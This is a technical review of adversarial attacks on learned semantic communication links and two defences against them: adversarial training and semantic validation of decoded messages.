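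If each number in a signal has unit power, changing every number by 0.3 adds a disturbance with 9 per cent of the signal's power, or −10.5 dB. Pixel changes cannot be converted to radio power in this way. When an attacker can disturb both the pixels and the radio signal, *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (2026) sets a separate limit for each disturbance, updates the two in turn and projects each onto its own limit.

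### Clean loss, adversarial loss and the clean cost

The last step of training usually lowers a mixture of both losses,

L_train = λ·L_clean + (1 − λ)·L_adv.

Goodfellow and colleagues set λ to 0.5, their first guess, because it worked well enough, and Slim and colleagues use the same value. With λ = 0, the formula becomes the pure min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues. Nan and colleagues achieve a similar mixture through the data. They first train the link without attacks, then apply randomly chosen attacks to half of the examples and leave the other half clean.

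A larger weight on the adversarial loss can make the link worse when nobody attacks. The decoder has to give the same output throughout the region that the attacker can reach around each source sentence. If the regions of two different sentences overlap, the decoder cannot decode both correctly throughout their regions, and it may fail to distinguish them even on clean signals, where it otherwise would have.

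In DeepSC, the loss on clean sentences depends strongly on where the disturbance is added during training. Slim and colleagues tested three places without fading, at 9 dB and ε = 0.3. Training at the output of the semantic encoder raised BLEU-1 under attack at that point from about 0.10 to 0.64, but lowered it by 0.26 on clean sentences. Training at the word embeddings raised the score under the matching attack from 0.71 to 0.85 and lowered the clean score by 0.086. Training at the output of the channel encoder lowered the clean score by close to zero, but also gained close to zero under attack, because the attack there did little damage even without this training.

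If a share q of messages is attacked at the output of the semantic encoder, adversarial training at that point raises the average score only when 0.54q exceeds 0.26(1 − q), that is, when q is above roughly one third. Few links are attacked that often, but a designer might still accept a lower average score if errors under attack are much more serious than ordinary ones.

Adversarial training does not always make a model less accurate on unperturbed inputs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiment, it lowered the error on unperturbed digits from 0.94 to 0.84 per cent, apparently because the extra examples reduced overfitting.

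Slim and colleagues replaced DeepSC's text decoder with a classifier that labels a sentence as positive or negative. On one set of sentences, accuracy without an attack fell from 0.834 to 0.490 after adversarial training at either the word embeddings or the output of the semantic encoder. Both of the resulting networks gave every sentence the same label. Of the four versions trained, only the one trained at the narrow output of the channel encoder kept working, with an accuracy of 0.838.

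A network that always assigns each of two classes a probability of one half is perfectly robust, with a cross-entropy of ln 2, or 0.69, whatever the attacker does. A useful classifier with a clean loss of 0.4 and an adversarial loss of 3 has an equally weighted loss of 1.7, so training favours the constant output. This is much less likely for text, since a uniform guess among 20,000 words has a cross-entropy of 9.9. The difference in loss explains well the failure at the word embeddings, where attacks did nearly all the damage to the classifier. It explains the failure at the semantic encoder less well, because an attack there left the ordinary classifier close to its clean accuracy. The explanation could still hold if the disturbances overwhelmed the network early in training, before it had learned to separate the classes. Slim and colleagues conjecture that four or more classes, or a budget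 of at most 0.1, would avoid the collapse.

### Semantic noise, masking and a shared codebook

Hu, Zhang and colleagues published an early application of adversarial training to semantic communication in *Robust Semantic Communications Against Semantic Noise* (2022), and extended it in *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook* (2022). They define "semantic noise" as anything that makes the receiver's interpretation differ from the intended one, but in practice they model it as an adversarial disturbance. In their main scenario, an attacker downloads a collection of images, alters each one slightly and uploads them again, and unsuspecting users then transmit them.

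The attack on the source takes five FGSM steps with projection. The perturbation budget is 0.012 in the first paper and 0.016 in the second. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are about 3 and 4 levels on the 0–255 scale of an 8-bit pixel. The first paper states an ℓ2 limit, but its sign formula is the solution for a limit on each coordinate (ℓ∞). The second paper states the ℓ∞ limit explicitly.

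Hu and colleagues also disturb the weights during training. Their objective is

min over θ, max over ν, of the average of max over δ of L(θ + ν; s + δ), with ‖ν‖ ≤ γ‖θ‖,

where ν is a small change to the weights and γ limits its relative size. Each round computes the image disturbances, moves ν one step in the direction that raises the average loss, and then updates θ to lower the loss at the disturbed weights. Each image has its own δ, but all images share ν. Training therefore favours weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low adversarial loss over weights that do well only at one exact setting. None of the published comparisons includes ordinary adversarial training without this addition, so its separate contribution remains unknown.

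The sender also counters disturbances by dividing each image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and discarding half of them. It is more likely to discard patches that disturbances usually affect. This removes part of the disturbance, but also part of the image. At a disturbance budget of 0.008, accuracy rose with the share of the image that the sender kept, while at 0.016 it was highest when the sender kept half.

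The other part is a discrete codebook, a list of 256 vectors that the sender and receiver share. The sender replaces each encoded patch with the nearest vector in the list and transmits only that vector's 8-bit index. A disturbance to the encoded patch changes the index, and therefore the vector the receiver gets, only if it moves the patch closer to a different entry. An additional loss term pushes the entries apart towards right angles. Two entries of length 1 at right angles are 1.41 apart, so a patch that starts exactly on one of them has to move at least 0.71 to be mistaken for the other.

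Hu and colleagues found that larger codebooks gave higher accuracy under attack, although 16 entries were already enough for accurate classification. By the explanation above, larger codebooks should be less robust because they leave less room between entries. However, they also represent the image better, and that benefit apparently outweighed the narrower margins.

The codebook also reduces the number of symbols sent. The 98 remaining patches need 784 bits, or 196 channel symbols at four bits each, while the first paper counts 20,432 symbols for a JPEG image. The JPEG figure includes a code that doubles the number of bits. With the same code, the new system would need 392 symbols, about 2 per cent of the JPEG total. Because the link now sends bits, a designer could also add an authentication tag.

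Both papers test classification on CIFAR-10. The second also tests image retrieval on Cars196, a set of 16,185 car photographs, and reconstruction on the much larger ImageNet. It reports that the complete system classified 68.7 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a white-box attack, compared with 9.5 per cent for a Transformer-based model and 8.2 per cent for a model based on ResNet, a standard image network. Mądry and colleagues' 46 per cent on the same dataset is not directly comparable, because their attacker could change each pixel by 8 steps, about twice as much as in the second paper.

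The complete system differs from the other two in several ways, so the gap of about 59 points does not measure the effect of adversarial training alone. Other comparisons come closer to measuring that effect, and Hu and colleagues plot them as curves and describe the differences in words.

| Versions compared | What differs | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Masked system with codebook, trained with and without attacks | Adversarial training | Much higher accuracy with it, especially at large budgets |
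| Complete system and a joint source-channel coding system, both adversarially trained | Masking, codebook and feature weighting | Much higher accuracy for the complete system |
| Masked system with codebook, adversarially trained, with and without feature weighting | A module that suppresses features linked to disturbances | Higher accuracy with it |

Adversarial training and the architecture, which combines masking with a codebook, therefore each contribute something the other does not. Every version has either both masking and a codebook or neither, so the experiments don't show how much of the architectural gain comes from each. The codebook may also have weakened the attack. Choosing the nearest entry has no usable gradient, so training copies the gradient past this step, and an attack that relies on the same approximation could miss more damaging disturbances.

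Hu and colleagues also attacked the received signal, using a single disturbance for all images. The attacker knows only the statistics of the radio path, so the algorithm simulates many paths, computes a disturbance for each, and averages the disturbances. This attack did less damage than the one on the source, and adversarial training did not obviously help against it. If the phase of the path is completely random, disturbances fitted to different simulated paths largely cancel in the average, and the remainder arrives with a phase the attacker could not predict. The attack may therefore have been little better than noise, which would leave little for adversarial training to improve.

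## How adversarial training fares against attacks it was not trained on

Adversarial training prepares a link for perturbations that enter at one point, are found by one kind of search and stay within one size limit. An attacker can change any of these, so a good score against the training attack is only a first result. A more demanding test changes one of them while keeping the trained weights fixed.

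### A different point of attack

Slim and colleagues ran such a test on DeepSC in September 2026. Besides the three versions trained with disturbances at a single point (the word embeddings, the semantic encoder's output or the channel encoder's output), they trained a fourth with disturbances at the first two points together. They attacked every version at all three points, again with ε = 0.3 and an SNR of 9 dB. They repeated the experiment on European and British parliamentary proceedings, with and without fading, and averaged the results of two training runs.

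The table gives BLEU-1 scores for the European proceedings over a channel without fading. Slim and colleagues report most results as changes from the undefended link, so several of these scores are the sum of the undefended score and the reported change, and may be off by 0.01.

| Training point | No attack | Attack on the word embeddings | Attack on the semantic encoder's output |
|---|---|---|---|
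| None | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| Word embeddings | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Semantic encoder's output | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.64 |

Adversarial training at the semantic encoder's output helps only against attacks at that same point. If the attacker moves upstream to the word embeddings, the encoder-trained link scores 0.444 lower than an undefended link on the European proceedings and 0.587 lower on the British proceedings. That link already scores 0.26 lower without an attack, which accounts for over half of the European gap. Its greater sensitivity to the disturbance accounts for the remaining 0.18 or so.

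Training at the word embeddings transfers much better. Under the attack on the semantic encoder, it gains 0.615, compared with 0.537 for matched training, which is done at the point attacked. Matched training makes the link steadier, with its score falling from 0.74 to 0.64 under attack while the embedding-trained link falls from 0.91 to 0.72. But the embedding-trained link still scores higher under attack because it starts higher. At 9 dB, a designer has no reason, on these results, to train at the semantic encoder's output alone. The order can change with the channel. Across SNRs from 0 to 18 dB, Slim and colleagues found the matched defence the most reliable, although defences from further upstream occasionally did better when there was no fading.

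No defence helped noticeably against the attack on the channel encoder's output. Embedding training lowered the score under this attack by 0.073, about as much as it lowered the score on clean inputs.

The direction of the signal offers a partial explanation. A disturbance added to the embeddings passes through the three Transformer layers of the semantic encoder, so training on it also exposes every later stage to the result. Training on a disturbance added after those layers never exposes them to corrupted input, and may even make them respond worse to it. If the encoder learns to spread sentences further apart at its output, so that a shift of 0.3 there matters less, it may also magnify small changes at its input. Slim and colleagues leave explanations based on amplification to future work.

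Slim and colleagues' joint defence computes two separate PGD disturbances for each batch, one at the embeddings and one at the semantic encoder's output. Its gains under the encoder attack are comparable to those of encoder training, and it removes much of the failure under the embedding attack, so it is clearly better than encoder training alone. However, embedding training alone already does well against both attacks, and Slim and colleagues do not claim that the joint defence beats it.

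Fading reduces the loss from training at the wrong point from 0.444 to 0.066, and it also reduces the benefit of training at the right one.

### How demanding the layer test was

The attack in this test is weak for PGD. It takes three steps, against five in training, and both use a step size of 1.0, which is coarse for a budget of 0.3. If the loss peaks at a perturbation of 0.1 in one coordinate, a search with small steps can find the peak, but this one can only jump between −0.3 and +0.3. The attack also starts from zero, whereas Mądry and colleagues used random starting points.

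A better search could lower both of the defended link's figures, 0.27 and 0.64, so a weak attack cannot explain the failure under the embedding attack. The gap between the defended and undefended links is less certain, because a better search would also degrade the undefended link. An earlier experiment by Slim and colleagues used a more conventional step of 0.1 but tested only attacks on the embeddings.

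All three points also lie inside the sender. An intruder who can alter 5,120 numbers in the middle of the encoder can probably replace the sentence before encoding, and robustness would not prevent that. The experiment is more informative about how robustness carries over between stages than about a likely attack. An outsider could more easily change the words, but Slim and colleagues exclude such attacks. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a form of adversarial training that extends to changes that preserve the meaning of the source. Training on paraphrases would be an example.

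### Classifiers that give one answer

Slim and colleagues found that the sentiment classifiers collapsed on both film reviews (SST2) and business reviews (Yelp), with and without fading. In all four settings, the three defences that included the embeddings or the semantic encoder's output ended with an accuracy between 0.490 and 0.500 on clean sentences. The researchers also measured how well the encoder's output separated positive from negative sentences, by dividing the squared distance between the class averages by the spread within the classes. This ratio was between 1.6 and 3.4 for working classifiers and below 0.001 for the collapsed ones. The encoder had stopped separating the two classes, so the fault was not confined to the final layer.

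If the researchers had reported only accuracy under attack, a collapsed network could have looked robust wherever the attack pushed the undefended classifier's accuracy below 50%.

The surviving defence, trained at the channel encoder's output, kept a clean accuracy of 0.838 to 0.889, but under attacks on the embeddings it did worse than the undefended classifier in every setting, by 0.05 to 0.11 on SST2 and by about 0.31 on Yelp. Slim and colleagues suggest that longer sentences give the attacker more to disturb. Yelp sentences average 21.4 tokens, against 15.0 for SST2, so the attacker has 43 per cent more coordinates to work with. That seems too small an increase to explain a loss about three to six times as large as on SST2.

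Most defences for image links protect against only one point of attack. Fallahreyhani and colleagues list ten earlier defences and classify only two as fully covering both a disturbed source and a disturbed channel. They warn that defences confined to the transmitter may remain sensitive to attacks other than the one expected. Their own link combines protection at both ends and was up to 13 percentage points more accurate than the strongest competing defence under PGD attacks on the source image.

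### Disturbances from a generator

An attacker can also keep the point of attack and change how the disturbance arises. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack of 2019 used one fixed vector for all messages. Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, trained a perturbation generator G instead. Its input is a random vector z, which they call the trigger, and its output G(z) is a disturbance. Training adjusts the generator to

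maximise E[ L(g(y + G(z)), g(y)) ] subject to ‖G(z)‖² ≤ P_max,

where y is the received signal with its noise and the loss L compares the decoder's output with and without the disturbance. A rescaling step shortens any output that exceeds the power limit. Each new trigger gives a new disturbance. To imitate an attacker who cannot synchronise with the transmitter, Bahramali and colleagues also rotate the phase of each disturbance by a random angle.

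Two optional terms shape the disturbances further. One rewards distance between successive outputs, so that they do not all look alike. The other comes from a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the disturbances from Gaussian noise while the generator learns to fool it. Adding this term lowers the discriminator's F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) from 0.99 to about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, and weakens the attack only a little. But the Gaussian noise in this comparison has the same average and spread as the disturbances, so the discriminator cannot use the most obvious sign of an attack, the extra power. *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise* (2026) still models the attacker as a generator of this kind, but limits the strength of the noise because energy monitors at the receiver would easily detect strong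 noise.

Bahramali and colleagues then tested adversarial training on three systems: the sixteen-message autoencoder, a network that recognises the modulation of a radio signal, and a neural receiver for OFDM, the multi-carrier format of Wi-Fi and mobile networks. The defender trains the target network for one epoch, generates disturbances against it, adds the disturbed signals to the training data and trains on the enlarged set. The defender knows the architecture of the attacker's generator and has the same training data, but does not have the generator's weights, so it trains its own copy.

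On the defended autoencoder, a generator with a quarter of the signal's power (−6 dB) raised the block error rate by four orders of magnitude. The single fixed vector had almost no effect at similar power. On the OFDM receiver, the generator multiplied the bit error rate by nine. An error rate can rise by four orders of magnitude only if it is one in 10,000 or less without an attack, so the largest increases come from good channels.

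The difference in results between the two attacks is partly due to a difference in how the defender trained. The defender facing the fixed vector estimated it from 10,000 known transmissions and then trained on the estimate, so the training and test disturbances were nearly identical. The defender facing the generator trained on the outputs of a different network. Bahramali and colleagues conclude that no decoder can feasibly learn all the disturbances a generator can produce.

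With little noise, a link with well-spaced signals and a good decoder should resist most of these disturbances, but the training procedure in this experiment did not produce one. The autoencoder sends seven complex numbers, or fourteen real ones, so sixteen signals of unit energy could point in the positive and negative directions along eight of the fourteen axes. The closest pairs would then be √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, with the midpoint 0.71 from each signal. A disturbance at −6 dB has a length of 0.5, so without noise it could not move any signal past a midpoint, whatever its direction.

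### Subtracting an estimated disturbance

In the second defence that Bahramali and colleagues examined, the receiver estimates the disturbance and subtracts it from the incoming signal, leaving the decoder unchanged. Radio systems regularly send pilots, which are signals the receiver knows in advance. Subtracting the known pilot from the received signal leaves the noise plus the disturbance. Averaging this remainder over 10,000 pilots reduces the amplitude of the random noise a hundredfold. If the attacker always sends the same vector and it arrives with the same phase, the average is an almost exact copy of it. The defence worked completely against this fixed vector.

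Against a generator, the outcome depended on what the defender knew. In all three cases below the defender also knew the attacker's power limit.

| Defender | Knowledge | What the receiver subtracts | Result for the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc | Pilot signals only | The average disturbance over 10,000 pilots | Weakens the attack, unless the generator is trained to vary its outputs |
| Structure-aware | The generator's architecture and training data | An output of the defender's own generator | More errors than without subtraction |
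| Perfect-aware | The generator's architecture and weights | An output of the attacker's generator | Removes the attack |

A short calculation explains most of this. Suppose that each disturbance δ has energy P and that the generator's outputs have the average m. After the receiver subtracts m, the energy that remains is on average

E‖δ − m‖² = P − ‖m‖².

Subtracting the generator's mean output m leaves an average energy of P − ‖m‖², where P is the average energy of an output. This is zero if all outputs are identical and P if they average to zero. The squared distance between two independent outputs averages 2(P − ‖m‖²), twice the energy that remains, so the attacker directly increases that energy by rewarding distance between outputs. In the experiment, this reward term cancelled the ad hoc defender's gain.

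The structure-aware defender subtracts a disturbance δ′ produced by a different generator from the attacker's. If δ′ is unrelated to the attacker's disturbance δ and both have energy P, their difference has energy 2P, so the defence doubles the power of the attack. On the modulation recogniser, the generator attack reduced accuracy from 0.69 to 0.23 despite this defence. Under the fixed-vector attack, accuracy was 0.67 when the receiver subtracted its estimate of the vector.

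The perfect-aware result is harder to explain. A defender who knows the generator's weights still does not know the random trigger, and subtracting an output made with a different trigger leaves 2(P − ‖m‖²), which is more than subtracting the average leaves. The attack can disappear only if the defender also has the trigger or if the outputs are nearly identical. Bahramali and colleagues report that the outputs closely resembled each other before they added the distance term. They also consider it unrealistic for a defender to have the attacker's exact weights.

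### Training the link against an adversarial network

In the same year, Dong, Wang and Yao (2021), in *A Robust Adversarial Network-Based End-to-End Communications System With Strong Generalization Ability*, made the generator part of the training itself. They used the same kind of sixteen-message autoencoder. Their generator takes the transmitted signal x as its input, so it can fit each disturbance to the message, which an input-agnostic attacker cannot do. The decoder learns to minimise

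L(g(y), s) + L(g(y + εG(x)), s), with ε = 0.2,

while the generator learns to maximise the second term. Both keep changing throughout training, and the decoder never has a fixed set of disturbances to memorise.

Training a generator and a decoder against each other can fail to converge. Suppose the loss is θφ, and one player changes θ to lower it while the other changes φ to raise it. The equilibrium is at θ = φ = 0, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. Dong and colleagues add a penalty on the size of both players' gradients. In this example the penalty is proportional to θ² + φ², which pulls both parameters towards zero. They also recommend giving the generator and the decoder a similar number of layers so that neither overpowers the other.

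Dong and colleagues compared their link with an ordinary autoencoder, an adversarially trained one and a classical link with a Hamming code. They report three main findings:

- Under a white-box attack, their link did about as well as ordinary adversarial training, and better than the classical link.
- Under a black-box attack, ordinary adversarial training failed, while their link stayed close to its error rate without an attack.
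- Without an attack, ordinary adversarial training raised the error rate considerably, while their link kept a low one.

The second finding is too narrow to support their conclusion that their link can withstand various unknown disturbances. The two attacks took their vectors from different sources but used the same method, Sadeghi and Larsson's search for a single message-independent vector. The black-box version computed the vector on a fully connected decoder and applied it to a link with a convolutional decoder. The description of the white-box test also suggests that one set of disturbances, computed on the fully connected decoder, was used against all the systems, including the classical link, which has no gradient. If so, nobody computed an attack from the hardened decoder's own weights.

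The loss of performance on clean signals may be small because the disturbances used in training were weak. If the generator's output has the same normalisation as the encoder's, a factor of 0.2 gives the disturbance 4 per cent of the signal's energy (−14 dB), about a sixth of the power in Bahramali and colleagues' test at −6 dB. Dong and colleagues do not give the strength of the disturbances in the ordinary adversarial training they compare with, so the difference in clean performance could come from the strength as well as from the design. They also did not attack the finished link with a newly trained generator. The survey by Zhang and colleagues still lists generative models as adaptive attackers during training among the defences available in 2026.

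### SemAdv and SemMixed

The 2021 generator is designed to cause errors in every message. In 2023, Nan and colleagues introduced SemAdv, a version designed to make the receiver misread one class of image, such as cars, while leaving the other classes alone. The generator still has no access to the message, so each disturbance has to cause an error if the image shows a car but not if it shows a ship. The training objective rewards errors on the target class and includes terms that protect the other classes and encourage variety among the disturbances. The attacker can also choose which wrong answer the receiver should give.

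The attacks were tested on an image link called MobileSC, whose output went to a classifier. The channel had fading and an SNR of 10 dB, and the disturbances were 4 dB below the signal. SemAdv reduced accuracy on the target class by 17 percentage points on MNIST digits, 18 on CIFAR-10 and 60 on a ten-class part of ImageNet, while other classes lost less than 10. The 2021 generator did more damage overall. On CIFAR-10 it made the classifier assign nearly every image to the same class. It also halved the peak signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructed digits, while SemAdv barely changed that ratio.

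Nan and colleagues call SemAdv imperceptible for this last reason. It would be easy to notice in the radio signal, because at −4 dB the disturbance has 40 per cent of the signal's power, four times as much as the noise, and raises the total received power by about 36 per cent.

Their defence, SemMixed, is the half-clean, half-attacked training described earlier. For each attacked batch, it chooses at random between SemAdv and the 2021 generator. It starts from an already trained link because training with strong disturbances from the start did not seem to help. The class that SemAdv targets also changes from batch to batch, since a defender cannot know which class an attacker will choose. For comparison, the researchers also trained one version with each generator alone. They plot the results for each class and describe the pattern in words.

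| Training attack | Tested with SemAdv | Tested with the 2021 generator |
|---|---|---|
| None | Large loss of accuracy | Large loss of accuracy |
| 2021 generator only | Accuracy improves, but image quality remains poorly protected | Matched attack: strong protection |
| SemAdv only | Matched attack: strong protection | Accuracy improves, but image quality remains poorly protected |
| Both (SemMixed) | Accuracy comparable to matched training | Accuracy comparable to matched training |

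Training on either generator gave some protection against the other. The single-attack versions were much more uneven across classes than SemMixed, so an attacker might still exploit a weak class even when the average was good. With adversarial training, average accuracy on MNIST came close to 100 per cent under both attacks. On CIFAR-10 it remained about 5 per cent below its level without an attack.

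SemMixed trained on both test attacks, so its advantage in the bottom row is expected. The comparison includes no third attack, although the researchers had already used PGD and plain jamming against the undefended link. Training also updates only the link and keeps the two generators' weights fixed. SemMixed therefore shows that one set of weights can handle two known generators. Whether it would withstand a generator trained on the hardened link remains open.

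### A different power

An attack can also differ in strength from those used in training. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROME*, point out that adversarial training usually assumes one power level. A link trained against strong attacks tends to do poorly against weak ones, and worse than a link without adversarial training when there is no attack. They describe SemMixed's performance as only average because, although its clean batches reduce the problem, its weights are fixed after training and have to serve every situation.

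Changing the attack's power can also make tests of a defence misleading. Earlier generators apply the power limit only after the network has determined the shape of the disturbance. According to Zhou and colleagues, such an attack can become much less effective if it is used at a different power from the one it was trained at. A tester who scales an old generator up or down may therefore conclude that a link is robust when the attack was poorly suited to the new power. The generator built by Zhou and colleagues takes the limit as an input, so it can produce a different shape for each power. It assumes that the attacker knows the whole model and the statistics of the channel, but not the current signal or the exact path.

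Zhou and colleagues train several classifiers with different degrees of robustness instead of settling on a single compromise. A detector estimates whether a disturbance is present and how strong it is, and the receiver weights the classifiers' outputs accordingly. They report that in simulated image classification this method adapts well across power levels and when there is no attack. The method depends on the detector, which is itself a neural network that an attacker could try to deceive.

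A real attacker would also struggle to choose the transmit power that gives a ratio such as −4 dB, because the attacker does not know how strong the legitimate signal is at the receiver. *DeepGuard* (2025) notes that studies of attacks on learned image links, including Hu's and Nan's, are mainly numerical simulations.

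## Checking decoded messages against known constraints

Semantic validation, the second defence, has no settled name in the literature. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2020) describes knowledge-based rejection. *Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2022) uses the term consistency verification, and *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) sorts observations into constraint-compliant and constraint-noncompliant sets. Most of the measurements come from image classifiers, with no encoder, channel or decoder.

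### The test and what follows it

A validator starts with a test on the decoded output ŝ:

V(ŝ, k) = 1 if ŝ is in C(k), and 0 otherwise.

Here k is what the receiver already knows, such as earlier messages or readings from its own sensors, and C(k) is the set of outputs that the constraints allow. Some validators instead compute a score φ for how badly the output breaks the constraints, and set V = 1 if φ is at most a threshold τ.

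The designer also needs a rule for what the receiver does after the check. If V = 1, the receiver accepts the output. If V = 0, it can reject the message, ask the sender to resend it, repair it, or use a safe default such as the last accepted value.

An attacker can exploit each of these responses. If the receiver rejects invalid outputs, an attacker who only wants to block messages just has to make the output invalid. If the receiver falls back on a safe default, the attacker can force it to use that default. Retransmission works well when noise caused the failure. If 1 per cent of legitimate transmissions fail independently, two failures in a row happen once in 10,000 messages. But a legitimate message that breaks a badly written rule fails every time, and a persistent attacker gets another attempt with each request. If the validator catches 90 per cent of false outputs, independently each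 time, the attacker has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting at least one through in five attempts.

### Kinds of constraint

Format and grammar are the simplest constraints to write down. A machine might accept only commands of the form "set valve 3 to 40 per cent", with valve numbers from 1 to 12. The protocol's designer supplies these rules, and they are more likely to be out of date than wrong. If a new command is added to the sender's software but not to the receiver's list, the receiver rejects that command every time. An attacker would have to tamper with the receiver's software to change the rules. It is usually easier to change the 3 in the message to an 8, and the altered command still passes the format check.

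Engineers who know the equipment and its surroundings set the physical limits. They might allow temperatures between −30 and 10 °C in a cold store. A validator with these limits would reject a correct reading of 60 °C during a fire. Such errors may be rare, but they affect the most urgent messages. An attacker who can edit the limits can widen them without causing any visible fault.

Checks for consistency over time compare each message with the receiver's record of earlier ones. Suppose a lorry reports its position every second, cannot exceed 30 metres per second and measures its position to within 5 metres. A simple validator might accept any report within 35 metres of the last one. An attacker who shifts the reported position by a further 30 metres each time passes every check, and after a minute a parked lorry appears to be 1.8 kilometres away. When the attack ends, the validator rejects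 the lorry's correct reports because it compares them with the last false position it accepted.

A second sensor avoids this problem if the attacker cannot reach it. For example, a receiver could compare the distance in a decoded camera message with its own radar reading. But a badly calibrated radar causes repeated false rejections, and an attacker who controls the radar can make the receiver reject legitimate messages. With only two sensors, the receiver can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong.

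Logical rules, such as "every cat is an animal" and "no vehicle is an animal", connect the labels that a network assigns to the same input. Experts in the subject write these rules, and Melacci and colleagues consider this less work than labelling many images by hand. A wrong rule affects particular classes. For example, "every bird flies" makes the validator reject correct outputs for penguins, however good the channel is. An attacker could also add an exception to a rule so that the validator accepts one particular false output and treats everything else as before.

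A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (valve 3, belongs to, cooling circuit), and the receiver can refuse a message that contradicts them. Some graphs come from public databases. In others, the communicating parties add facts during use, which gives an attacker an opportunity to add false ones. If 15 per cent of the triples are false, a check that uses one random triple has a 15 per cent chance of relying on a false one. For a check that chains three random triples, the chance of relying on at least one false triple is 1 − 0.85³, or 39 per cent. An attacker can do more harm than random errors by inserting a triple that supports a particular false message. The receiver may then accept that message and refuse the true one.

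### Outputs that are valid and false

These constraints rule out outputs that cannot be right but usually leave many others, so an attacker can still succeed with an output that is valid but wrong. In the sixteen-message autoencoder, for example, all sixteen outputs are valid, so a format check would reject none of them.

Suppose a receiver handles 10,000 messages, 100 of them attacked, and 30 of the attacks produce valid outputs. The validator passes all 30. It catches 90 per cent of the 70 invalid outputs, or 63, and misses the other 7, so 37 false messages pass. It also refuses 1 per cent of the 9,900 honest messages, or 99.

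| Attacks that produce valid outputs | Attacks caught | False messages accepted | Honest messages refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 10 | 99 |
| 30% | 63 | 37 | 99 |
| 95% | about 5 | about 95 | 99 |

If a share v of attacks produces valid outputs and the validator catches a share c of the invalid ones, it catches c(1 − v) of all attacks. Even a validator that caught every invalid output would let 30 attacks through in the middle row and 95 in the bottom row. To catch more, the designer needs constraints specific to each message, such as a second sensor's view of the same object or a protected summary from the sender.

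False rejections matter more as the attacks improve. In the middle row, the validator prevents 63 false messages but refuses 99 honest ones, so it is worth having if a false message does at least 1.6 times as much harm as a refused honest one. In the bottom row, a false message has to do at least 22 times as much harm. If only one message in 10,000 is attacked, it has to do about 160 times as much, even with v at 30 per cent.

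Mahmood and Elhamifar measured how far an attacker can raise the share of valid outputs. They attacked image classifiers that assign several labels to each photograph, using two photograph collections, one with 35 labels and the other with 116. They built a tree of labels from WordNet, a public database of word meanings. In this tree, for example, "vehicle" is the parent of "car". The validator required that whenever a parent label was on, at least one of its children was on too.

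The attacker knew the classifier and used PGD to remove one label the classifier had assigned. No pixel value could change by more than 0.004, which is about 1/255 of the full range if values run from 0 to 1. The attacks differed in how they treated the remaining labels. The table gives the range over three classifiers and both collections.

| Treatment of the other labels | Attacks that changed the target label | Share of these that a check of the whole tree caught |
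|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 90–100% | 37–95% |
| Hold them all fixed | 87–99% | 84–95% |
| Change related labels to match, ignore the rest | 95–100% | 37–84% |
| Change related labels to match, hold the rest fixed | 93–100% | 0% |

Holding every other label fixed makes the attack easy to detect. If the attacker removes "bicycle" and leaves "vehicle" on, the output breaks the rule unless the image contains another vehicle. The attack in the bottom row removes both labels, so the check does not detect it.

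Respecting the rules also didn't make this attacker noticeably less successful. In five of the six combinations of classifier and collection, the attack in the bottom row changed its target more often than the one that held all other labels fixed, and in the sixth it was only 0.1 percentage points behind. This is probably because the classifiers had learned to switch related labels on and off together, which made a consistent false answer easier to produce than an inconsistent one. The same could happen in a learned decoder, which trains only on valid messages.

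The detection rates cover only attacked images, so they do not include false rejections. The validator would also reject some unattacked images, because a classifier's ordinary mistakes can contradict the tree.

### Logical rules with a rejection threshold

Melacci and colleagues studied a validator that tolerates small contradictions. Their image classifiers give each label a score between 0 and 1, and the rule "if A and B, then C" becomes the penalty

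A · B · (1 − C).

For the rule that every cat is an animal, an output with scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal" has a penalty of 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. If the score for "animal" rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.045. The validator adds up the weighted penalties for all rules and rejects the output if the total exceeds the threshold τ.

An output with every score close to zero satisfies all the if-then rules, because none of the "if" parts is true. An attacker could therefore evade the check by pushing every score towards zero. To prevent this, Melacci and colleagues also require at least one label to be on.

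The experiments used three image collections. One has 33 labels for animals and their features, with rules such as "if it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird". CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 broader groups, and its rules mainly assign classes to groups. PASCAL-Part has 64 labels for objects and their parts, with rules such as "a handlebar belongs to a bicycle or a motorbike".

Rejecting outputs that broke the rules clearly improved the results against an attacker who did not know the rules and computed the perturbations on a substitute classifier. The improvement depended on how rich the rules were. On CIFAR-100, the attack often produced a wrong class together with its matching broader group, so the output satisfied the rules even though the attacker had not tried to satisfy them. The other two datasets had richer rules, which gave better detection on average.

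Melacci and colleagues count every refusal of an attacked image as correct, so a validator that refused everything would get a perfect score under attack. The results therefore mean little without the false rejection rate. They chose τ to refuse about 10 per cent of the unattacked validation images. At that rate, the validator in the example with 10,000 messages would refuse 990 unattacked messages instead of 99. Lowering τ caught more attacks but also refused more clean images.

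A single threshold for the sum of all penalties can also miss a clear contradiction. On unattacked PASCAL-Part images, the total averaged about 2.4 for a classifier trained without the rules. A rule with the usual weight of 1 can add at most 1 to this total, so one completely broken rule may not stand out from ordinary errors. Melacci and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each rule, with lower thresholds for important rules.

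Designers can also use the rules during training, by adding the penalties to the loss. This lowered the average total on PASCAL-Part to 0.84 and slightly improved classification on all three collections. But rejection on PASCAL-Part worked better with the classifier that had not been trained on the rules. Melacci and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of recognising small object parts, which leads to mistakes that disrupt training. They also describe a more general conflict between training on the rules and using them to detect attacks. If a network obeys the rules equally well on ordinary images and on the unusual ones around them, a broken rule no longer indicates an attack.

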